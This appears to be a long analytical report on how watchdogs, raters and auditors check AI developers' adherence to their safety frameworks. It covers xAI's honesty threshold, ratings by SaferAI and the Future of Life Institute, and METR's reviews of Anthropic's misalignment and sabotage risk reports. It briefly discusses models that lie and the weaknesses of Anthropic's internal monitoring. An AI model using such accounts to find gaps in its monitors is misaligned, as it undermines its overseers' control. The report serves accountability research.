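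xAI's defense was that the model was designed for coding, so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher replied that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it works as an agent, as coding models often do. That is a good argument about safety, but for adherence the important question is whether xAI had written an exception for coding models into its rule. Gallagher mentions none. If there was none, this was about as clear a breach as outsiders can find, because the rule, the score and the release were all public.

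Gallagher writes that Grok 4.1 Thinking, the next xAI model in the account, had an "honesty rate" of 49 percent, just below the threshold. That term needs correcting, because the threshold limits how often a model lies and the comparison makes sense only if 49 percent was the rate of lying.

The group continues to compare companies' promises with their disclosures. In September 2026, it said that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including those for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

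### Automated capture

Computers can copy company documents far more reliably than volunteers can. Open Terms Archive, a project that records the terms of online services, has a collection covering companies that offer generative AI. Since 11 November 2025, it has tracked 56 documents from 12 services, checking each one twice a day from a server in Bremen, Germany. A university research group there reuses the data in its own archive of platform policies. The collection began too late to help with the disputes of 2024, and it concentrates on companies' rules for using their products, so it can't replace a register of safety promises.

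Someone still has to read the results. Checking 56 documents twice a day requires 112 comparisons a day. If one in a hundred produced a false alarm, a person would have to dismiss about eight false alarms a week.

Some reported changes are false alarms. In one comparison of OpenAI's framework page, ConductAtlas displayed a change to the "Keep reading" list of other articles. In another, its summary described the "removal" of several linked system cards from OpenAI's safety page between copies dated 19 August and 5 September 2026. According to ConductAtlas's fuller record of that change, readers could still open the cards after clicking a "Load more" button. A watchdog that relied on the short summary might have accused OpenAI of withdrawing its safety reports.

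The date a service first saved a text can also mislead readers about when it was published. ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026) covers the lapses that Anthropic admitted in October 2024, but it gives 11 July 2026 as the date of first capture. A careless reader could conclude that Anthropic waited 21 months to disclose them. ConductAtlas warns that a model generated its analysis and that no person had read it.

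Automated copies can also be incomplete. A text-only copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, has the labels "Published" and "Last updated" with no dates after them. Location can matter too, because Open Terms Archive saves what a server in Germany receives, and a company may show American readers another version. A German copy from Monday and an American one from Tuesday could therefore differ even if the company edited nothing, so a watchdog should compare copies from the same country.

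### Changed promises, ambiguous words and silence

A watchdog can establish exactly what changed in a document and still misjudge what the change means. In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed from its Transparency Hub, a page previously called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", commitments it had made to the White House in 2023. They included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that this was not "a change in substance", that the company still followed the commitments and that it was working on a fix, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

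The Midas Project was right about the deletion, but a deletion from a page is not enough to show that a company has withdrawn a promise. The deletion still deserved attention because the page was meant to help people track those commitments. By July 2026, Anthropic was presenting the Transparency Hub as an account, organised by subject, of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments.

When a company withdraws a promise, a register should record the old and new wording and the date of each. It should call the change a breach only if the company acted before the new wording took effect. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy bound it to pause unilaterally. Readers can reasonably feel misled by a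 change that broke no rule. In her account of the Watchtower's findings, Gallagher separates companies that ignored their rules from those that changed them.

Ambiguous wording led to the claim about Anthropic's autonomy threshold that Stein-Perlman later retracted. Watchdogs write ambiguous sentences too. In its release about the Seoul promises, the Midas Project said that most companies had "failed to live up to every component", which could mean that they missed all the components or at least one. The milder reading is more likely, because Meta had published a framework earlier that month. But a hurried reporter could easily have chosen the other.

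Missing test results are harder to interpret, because a company that publishes none may not have run any tests, or may have run them and kept the results private. Missing results prove a breach only if the company had promised to publish them and the deadline has passed. Otherwise they are a reason to ask the company whether it ran the tests, though a refusal to answer doesn't prove a breach either.

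A watchdog's mistakes are easier to correct when it shows the evidence for its claims. It also helps to mark corrections, as watchdogs ask companies to do with their own changes. When Obsolete updated its article about Anthropic's ASL-4 promise, it added a note at the top telling readers what it had changed.

### Whether exposure discourages precise promises

Publicising breaches could encourage companies to make vaguer promises. xAI set a numerical limit, and critics could accuse it of breaking that limit within a week. A company that had promised only to "take honesty seriously" could have released the same model without facing that accusation. A reader of Obsolete's article made the related point that it was good to expose Anthropic's retreat, but that critics should make clear that companies that neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable precautions were far worse.

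There is little evidence on how often this happens. Google DeepMind's caution about making commitments suggests that companies think about being held to what they write. But DeepMind published its framework, with its vague language about aims and intentions, twelve days before AI Lab Watch announced its commitments page. Criticism based on that page can't have caused the vagueness, although DeepMind may have expected something like it.

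A calculation with invented numbers shows when the objection holds. Suppose a company gains 10 points from being trusted to keep a promise and loses 4 by keeping it. It loses 30 points for a serious public breach, and watchdogs catch half of all breaches.

| Company | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a precise promise and ignores it | 10 − 0.5 × 30 | −5 |
| Tries to keep it, with a 10% chance of a lapse | 10 − 4 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 | 4.5 |
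| Tries to keep it, with a 60% chance of a lapse | 10 − 4 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 | −3 |
| The same, but critics make a minor lapse cost only 3 | 10 − 4 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 3 | 5.1 |
| Makes a vague promise and ignores it, with a 5% chance of being caught | 10 − 0.05 × 30 | 8.5 |

The prospect of exposure deters companies from making promises they don't intend to keep, as it should. It also deters sincere companies from making promises if lapses are likely and critics treat every lapse as serious. In that case, critics can help by responding in proportion, criticizing a company less for running a test three days late than for releasing a model above its limit.

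The last row is harder to fix. Watchdogs can't catch many breaches of a vague promise, but they can try to reduce the trust a company gains from making one. If that gain fell from 10 points to 1, the company would no longer benefit from ignoring the promise (1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.5).

One way to do this is to keep a register of what every company ought to do, whether or not it has promised to, and mark each item as not promised, promised or done. Making a promise then counts as progress, and a company that says nothing is marked "not promised" on every item. But a company can get items marked "promised" by making vague statements that take little effort, so whoever keeps the register also has to judge how specific each promise is. The Midas Project's Seoul register avoided part of the problem because all sixteen companies had made the same promise, so even those that had published nothing could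 be checked against it.

Companies can also make precise promises easier to keep by attaching conditions to them. AI Lab Watch suggested that companies promise to take certain safety measures if warning signs appear. For steps that would be expensive and ineffective if only one company took them, it suggested promising to act once the company was assured that all the other leading developers would too. Outsiders could hold a company to such a promise only if the company also explained what would count as assurance, as AI Lab Watch recommended.

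### Money and staff

AI Lab Watch depended largely on one person. Stein-Perlman wrote all twelve posts published in the site's newsletter between May 2024 and June 2025. None appeared between early November and mid-April, when OpenAI released o1 and Google replaced its first framework. Stein-Perlman wrote elsewhere about some other developments in those months, including Meta's new framework. A later forum profile describes Stein-Perlman as researching donation opportunities and lists the website as past work.

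Lack of money may not have been the main problem. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, including $170,000 awarded early. The donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led an early funding round for Anthropic in 2021. The money was to go through Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, where critics and company staff have argued over several of these cases.

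The people in this field are closely connected. Mowshowitz, who wrote the critique of the o1 card, was one of three grant evaluators on a panel that recommended $94,000 of AI Lab Watch's total. In the same round, the fund recommended $548,000 for METR, $516,000 for Encode and $311,000 for SaferAI, all with Tallinn as the donor. These ties don't make the groups' findings wrong, and readers can check claims about public documents. But several groups that examine these companies could lose funding at the same time if Tallinn stopped donating.

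The Midas Project received a much smaller grant of about $31,000 from the same fund in 2024, also funded by Tallinn, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project*. The Midas Project describes itself as a nonprofit that relies on public donations, and most of the people in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. It keeps records on companies and also publicly presses them to change their behavior. Readers can check its quotations and dates, but its conclusions are one side of an argument.

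A small group is also easier to put under pressure. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI served Johnston with a subpoena at home as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. Landymore reported for Futurism that Johnston later said the company had asked for the names of all the former employees his group had spoken to and what they had discussed. A watchdog can compare archived web pages without confidential sources, but it may need such sources to learn why a company changed a page. People are less likely to talk if they expect OpenAI to obtain their names.

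## What company ratings measured

Several groups have turned the companies' public documents into grades or percentages. A low grade can mean that a company wrote a weak policy, published little, or broke its promises. Most of the ratings from 2024 to 2026 measured the strength of a policy or the amount of disclosure, so they are weak evidence on whether a company kept its promises.

### SaferAI's grades for policies

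In October 2024, SaferAI cut Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because of version 2.0 of the RSP. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions and was in effect asking the public to trust it. His example was the autonomy threshold. The earlier threshold was a 50 percent score on a set of tasks, and the new one was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or to speed up AI progress dramatically. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the science matured.

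In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one commenter agreed that the new policy was vaguer, but said the old thresholds had never been as precise as SaferAI claimed, because another part of version 1.0 suggested that the tasks were only illustrative. The commenter also said that the threshold for AI research was much higher than before and the deployment rules were somewhat weaker, but that the security standard was no weaker. Another commenter thought the security standard had become clearer about which attackers Anthropic had to keep out and how it would check that it could.

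The reply was right about the old tasks, which Anthropic had called placeholders. SaferAI's example also compares two different abilities, because the old threshold covered a model copying itself and the new one covers automating research. But outsiders could no longer compare a published score with a set number, so a lower grade for the policy was reasonable.

Papadatos's reasons for the cut were all about wording, not the lapses that Anthropic admitted on the day the new policy took effect. The cut was therefore not evidence that Anthropic had started to behave worse.

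SaferAI's 2024 ratings drew on all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored only the text of twelve frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored from 0 to 100 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. Google DeepMind got 20 percent, the median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard.

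SaferAI narrowed the evidence to companies' policies to make the comparison fairer to small companies, which publish fewer papers and system cards than large ones. But a company now gets no credit for a practice it describes only in other documents. In 2022, for example, Anthropic wrote about open-ended searches for new dangers, but SaferAI did not want to count this unless it appeared in the policy, because Anthropic might have stopped doing it.

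SaferAI took each framework at face value, so broken commitments didn't lower a company's score either. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The choice of evidence can also change the ranking. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its framework, but AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of safety practices, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

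SaferAI's scoring procedure included no step for companies to object. SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, because it had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. It disclosed this and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check for favoritism.

### Stein-Perlman's comparison of evaluation practices

In September 2024, Stein-Perlman compared how companies tested their models for dangerous capabilities, using a table of recommended practices such as covering the main threats, eliciting capabilities well, publishing methods and results, and giving outside evaluators good access. Stein-Perlman ranked Google DeepMind first, OpenAI level with Anthropic or slightly ahead of it, and Meta far behind. Most other developers, including xAI and Amazon, seemed to be doing nothing.

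Stein-Perlman's ranking came closer to rating conduct than SaferAI's did, but Stein-Perlman endorsed it only weakly. The table recorded whether a company had tests for a given danger but mostly left out their quality, although Stein-Perlman thought one good test was worth more than many bad ones. It also left out the capability thresholds and what a company planned to do if a model crossed them. A company could therefore rank first without having kept to its framework.

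Stein-Perlman also had to guess at practices that companies hadn't described. The table credited Anthropic with using chain-of-thought prompting, based partly on Anthropic's general discussion of elicitation and partly on conversations with its staff. Anthropic could have kept the credit by saying nothing, but in October it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked the technique, and Stein-Perlman published a correction.

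### The Future of Life Institute's report card

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published its first *AI Safety Index* in December 2024. Seven outside reviewers graded six companies on 42 indicators. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
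| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| OpenAI | D+ | C |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | F |
| Meta | F | D+ |

OpenAI's 2026 grade appears as C in the results table and as C+ in the text above it. Its score was 2.28, just under the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+ on the American scale, so C looks right. The leading companies' higher grades aren't clear evidence that the companies improved, because the indicators and some of the reviewers had changed since 2024.

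In the 2026 edition, reviewers graded each company in six domains, and the institute averaged the results. One domain covered the text of the company's safety framework. Another was risk assessment, in which reviewers were supposed to look at tests the company had carried out and ignore its promises. The other four were information sharing, governance, current harms, and plans for controlling far more capable AI, so the overall grade also depended on things unrelated to a framework, such as watermarks and military contracts. The indicator closest to adherence covered whether a company had met its Seoul commitments, and it was one of ten in the information-sharing domain.

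Disclosure has a large effect on the result. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing. If it had got Mistral's D- there and kept its other grades, its average would have fallen by about 0.4 points (2.6 ÷ 6), from 2.66 to slightly below OpenAI's 2.28. It would probably have fallen further, because the reviewers also relied on published evidence in the other domains. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also describes the grades as based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures.

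Companies could add to the evidence by answering a 35-question survey, and five of the nine did. Answering it was also one of the information-sharing indicators. xAI did not respond to the 2026 survey, which may have contributed slightly to its F, but the reviewers also objected to large gaps in its testing and to sexual images its chatbot had generated.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or has disclosed little about them. It also has to assume that official reports are true. It set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain and kept individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how a reviewer weighed missing information against evidence of poor practices.

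The reviewers especially criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause. That is a fair reason to give a policy a lower rating, but it doesn't show that the companies had broken the rules in force.

### Two studies of follow-through

The Midas Project came closer to measuring adherence in February 2025, when it checked how far sixteen companies had kept their promises from the Seoul summit. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part by the 10 February deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

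The count of ten is a better measure of adherence than the letter grades, which also reflect how good each policy was. The Midas Project criticised vague thresholds even at companies that had published on time, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The tracker's maker advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and invited feedback from anyone who thought one was wrong. The grades were one person's opinion of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, of how companies had carried them out.

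The Seoul promise included publishing a framework, so a company with none online by the deadline had broken that promise. Mistral and Z.ai, which had both signed, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Checking whether a document exists is easy, but policies with large loopholes get full credit. In its framework, Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It was debatable whether either document was a commitment.

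The other study covered the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to sixteen companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

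The companies averaged 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3. For each indicator, a company got a 1 if the researchers found enough public evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 if they did not. A 0 could mean that the company broke its promise, kept it privately, or published evidence that the researchers missed, so the average doesn't mean that companies broke 47 percent of their promises. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments required the companies to report anything publicly.

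A score of 1 can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produced either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers chose to give credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it.

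Some of the published figures conflict. The average for securing model weights is 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the results table. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points for security in the text and all three in the table. The other companies earned 8 of the 48 available points (17 percent), and Palantir's three raise the total to 11 (23 percent). The overall average of 53.3 percent includes those three points and would be 52.7 percent without them. Wang and colleagues give the overall average as 54 percent in the abstract of the conference version.

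The choice of weights matters more than these errors. Counting each of the eight commitments equally lowers the average from 53 to 49 percent, partly because seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting, on which companies did fairly well.

Wang and colleagues don't mention giving the companies a chance to comment on their scores. A journalist at MIT Technology Review had contacted the first seven signatories in 2024, and six had explained how they were meeting the commitments. Answers from the companies would have helped show whether they had complied without disclosing it or had not acted, though someone would still have had to check the answers.

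### Whether published tests support the safety claims

In 2025, other reviewers asked whether published test results supported the companies' conclusions that their models were safe enough to release. A company can test on time and publish the results, as it promised, and still draw a conclusion the results don't justify.

Stein-Perlman reviewed the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that year and found that they mostly didn't support the companies' claims. OpenAI said its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. But o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and the company didn't explain why these results fell short of its threshold. Google DeepMind gave results for six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet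 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons but mostly didn't explain which tests led to this conclusion.

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' elicitation was often poor. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from an older version of Claude Sonnet, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain why. When Google DeepMind recalculated its result on another test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were bad, and outsiders couldn't see enough of the companies' methods to judge how typical the examples were.

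A commenter defended Anthropic's demanding thresholds by arguing that current tests are a poor measure of real-world ability, since they rarely require a long memory or learning on the job. That would be a reason to doubt that a high score means danger, but it would also make a low score weak evidence of safety.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more systematically, using STREAM, a checklist of what a company should report about its chemical and biological tests. They marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and sent the draft scores to the companies' safety teams for objections before finalizing them.

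The reports had large gaps. On their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 STREAM items that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. No company gave full details of its elicitation or said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies had not ignored an existing standard.

STREAM measures disclosure, but Reed and colleagues showed that missing details can change what a result seems to mean. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version in which the model picks one answer. The test's makers found that o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent on the harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer.

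Reed and colleagues also added human scores to Google DeepMind's results, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who took the harder version of the test. The results show that readers needed a better explanation of why Google DeepMind considered the model safe. They don't prove that Gemini was dangerous, since a model can do well on a written test without being able to help someone make a weapon.

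### The same conduct with different scores

Suppose Northlight, the invented developer, has a rival called Eastmoor. Each carries out eight of ten recommended safety practices. Northlight publishes evidence of seven practices and admits skipping one. Eastmoor publishes evidence of three and does not mention the other seven.

| How the rater treats missing evidence | Northlight | Eastmoor |
|---|---|---|
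| Counts it as a failure | 70% (7 of 10) | 30% (3 of 10) |
| Leaves it out of the calculation | 88% (7 of 8) | 100% (3 of 3) |
| Gives the lowest and highest possible scores | 70% to 90% | 30% to 100% |

The true figure for both companies is 80 percent. A rater who counts missing evidence as a failure, as Wang and colleagues did, puts Northlight 40 points ahead of Eastmoor, even though the two behave the same way. Leaving out the missing evidence is worse, because Eastmoor gets a perfect score by not disclosing its failures, while Northlight loses points for disclosing its own.

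The range is the only one of the three results that is accurate for both companies, but it often won't produce a ranking. If every 0 in the White House study could be a promise kept in private, Apple's score could be anywhere from 13 to 100 percent. Apple probably did not keep all the promises scored 0 in private, but the study's method can't rule that out.

Northlight's lead is misleading if people read the rating as a measure of adherence. The error is likely to be largest for security, where a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses. Companies can also improve their scores by publishing existing practices, which is usually easier than adopting new ones.

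Northlight deserves its lead if the rating is meant to measure disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* openly measures disclosure. Its researchers ask each company for a report, and in 2025 they gathered the information themselves for six companies that didn't send one, including Anthropic and xAI. Northlight should also score higher if it and Eastmoor had both promised to publish the evidence, because Eastmoor would have broken that promise.

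Rewarding disclosure can be useful even when no company has promised it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) listed ways companies could raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. Anthropic later published it, though there is no evidence that the rating was the reason. Publication did not by itself give staff any new protection, but it allowed outsiders such as AIWI to examine the policy and point out what it didn't cover.

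Raters can also give credit for evidence that has to stay secret. When a company said it was withholding a detail for security reasons, Reed and colleagues counted the item as reported if a third party had vouched for it. Under that rule, Eastmoor could catch up with Northlight without publishing anything sensitive if it let an independent party look at its records.

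## Reviews with inside access and legal duties to comply

An independent reviewer who could read a company's records could answer many of the questions that ratings leave open. Hardly anyone had that access in 2024. Companies gave some outsiders, such as the government institutes that tested o1, access to examine models, but not to check whether the company had followed its framework.

### Whether auditors or access were scarcer

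METR published a post partly to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would speak up if it saw something alarming. It had worked with companies under confidentiality agreements and said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

In October 2024, staff from METR and Anthropic discussed online why nobody was auditing the companies. A critic had suggested that a more ambitious version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy would have included strong third-party audits. An Anthropic employee replied that no outside group could yet carry out such an audit, which the employee called a "fabricated option". The employee added that Anthropic had committed to asking outside experts for feedback and was funding new evaluation groups.

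A METR staff member agreed that METR was short of people and couldn't promise to test every leading company's models at short notice. But the staff member thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle, especially to work that would take METR less time, such as going through a checklist of good practice or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe. The staff member wrote that it would be misleading to conclude that Anthropic wanted more oversight but couldn't find anyone useful to provide it.

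METR had the better argument about adherence. A reviewer checking whether a company finished a round of tests by its deadline mostly needs permission to read dated records, and an accountant could do it. The Anthropic employee was more convincing about harder judgements, such as whether testers had brought out a model's full ability, because few people outside the companies could make those judgements.

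### What a compliance reviewer would look at

Several of the earlier disputes depended on a record that the company may well have had and outsiders did not.

| Unanswered question | Record that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI settle on GPT-4o's "medium" rating before the launch? | The dated report to its Safety Advisory Group |
| Was the released o1 better at hacking than the version OpenAI tested? | Test logs that identify each checkpoint, including any later runs |
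| Did Claude Opus 4 trigger the ASL-3 tests before Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4? | The training log and the dates of the tests |
| When, if ever, did Anthropic decide that Mythos Preview posed significant extra risk? | Minutes, emails or approval forms |

Interviews can fill gaps in these records. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A reviewer can also compare what people say with the logs, which reporters relying on anonymous sources usually can't do.

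At the invented developer Northlight, a reviewer with the training log and the test schedule would quickly see that Heron's test began 18 days late. Finding the crashed tool would take longer, because the reviewer would have to read the individual test attempts.

### Three designs for a review

Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a compliance review, from a cheap one to a thorough one.

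| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations, system logs and test results |
| Method | Grade the framework's promises as written | A short list of specific checks | A full list of specific checks |
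| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company is not complying | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly for compliance experience and for handling secrets, but low for knowledge of AI. Evaluators such as METR know a lot about AI but had never carried out a compliance review, so the middle design pairs the two.

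The minimalist review would probably miss both of Northlight's lapses unless someone had reported them to the board. The middle review should find the late test, and the comprehensive review would also give the reviewer the test results that show the crash. Northlight could announce after any of the three that an independent firm had reviewed its compliance, so readers of such an announcement need to know what the reviewer saw.

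In the two stronger designs, the company or a contractor first turns each promise into controls, specific arrangements that a reviewer can check. For Northlight's promise to test on time, one control might be an automatic alert when a training run reaches the fourfold mark, and another might be a named person who has to start the test. The reviewer then checks a random sample, which can miss a rare lapse. If a company held twelve rounds of tests in a year, one of them late, and the reviewer checked four, the chance of missing the late one would be two in three (8 ÷ 12). Dates are quick to check, so a reviewer might as well check them all and sample only the transcripts.

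### Objections to compliance reviews

Companies worry that a reviewer might leak details of their security or training methods, or store them carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about twelve a year, but the risk of any one review is hard to estimate without knowing how many outsiders had access. Companies can reduce the risk by having reviewers read documents on site and by recording which files they open. A reviewer who is checking test dates also doesn't need access to model weights.

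The cost objection is more convincing for small developers than for large ones. Fees rise with the length of the review, but some of the work, such as negotiating terms and briefing staff, is about the same for a company of any size.

Independence is harder to arrange because the company usually chooses and pays the reviewer. A reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, especially if they also sell the company other services. Employees may withhold information out of loyalty or fear of retaliation. The company also has a legal reason to be wary of written findings, since a finding that it knew about a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence. If a law firm does the review, attorney-client privilege may protect the findings, but the public would then be less likely to see them.

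Access doesn't cure vague promises either. Homewood and colleagues point out that OpenAI called the risk thresholds in its first framework "speculative".

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees value in outside audits but worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, on the right version and by the agreed date.

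By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission reviews of their compliance with their own frameworks, according to Homewood and colleagues. Such reviews can stay entirely private, so outsiders may not learn the results.

### METR's October 2026 review

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's claims about risk, based partly on material the public couldn't see. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR didn't think the company had adequately supported that conclusion.

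The October 2026 review was about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown. It also argued that the company's safeguards, including monitoring of internal use by staff and systems, were likely to prevent a catastrophe from most other forms of misalignment. Anthropic thought the safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to work if severe misalignment was pervasive and unknown.

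Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on the safeguards and Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Reassurance based on the models' limits weakens every time Anthropic builds a more capable model.

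The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor edits in response to the company's pre-publication comments and changed none of its conclusions.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But a careful reader of the public version would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring, with no way to correct it.

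METR knew about these examples only because Anthropic's staff had put them in the internal report. In this review, METR had no monitoring logs to search, so it could not tell whether Anthropic had chosen typical cases or left out worse ones.

METR assessed whether Anthropic had made a good case that the danger was low. This was not a full compliance audit, in which an auditor would have gone through Anthropic's policy promise by promise and asked for evidence that the company had kept each one.

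### More access and more redactions

METR had much more access for its next two publications, both dated 5 November. One was *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

| | October review | November publications |
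|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | In the assessment of AI research, most of the evidence METR had found most informative |
| Conclusion about risk | Probably low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research |

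Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that the company had redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on it, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures are far more useful than silent redaction. But readers still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

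The extra access followed a pledge in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, partly so that they could verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments". He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives this account and adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

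A METR employee had suggested something similar in the 2024 discussion. The new arrangement supports METR's view at the time that companies could have offered more access. But it involved six people at one company, and a small organisation would quickly run out of staff at that rate.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and had no authority the company couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants.

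METR's published conclusions don't seem written to please Anthropic. It rejected the argument in one of the company's risk reports and called the case in another far from adequate. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR has access by Anthropic's agreement, whereas a bank can't refuse its supervisor.

### When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review

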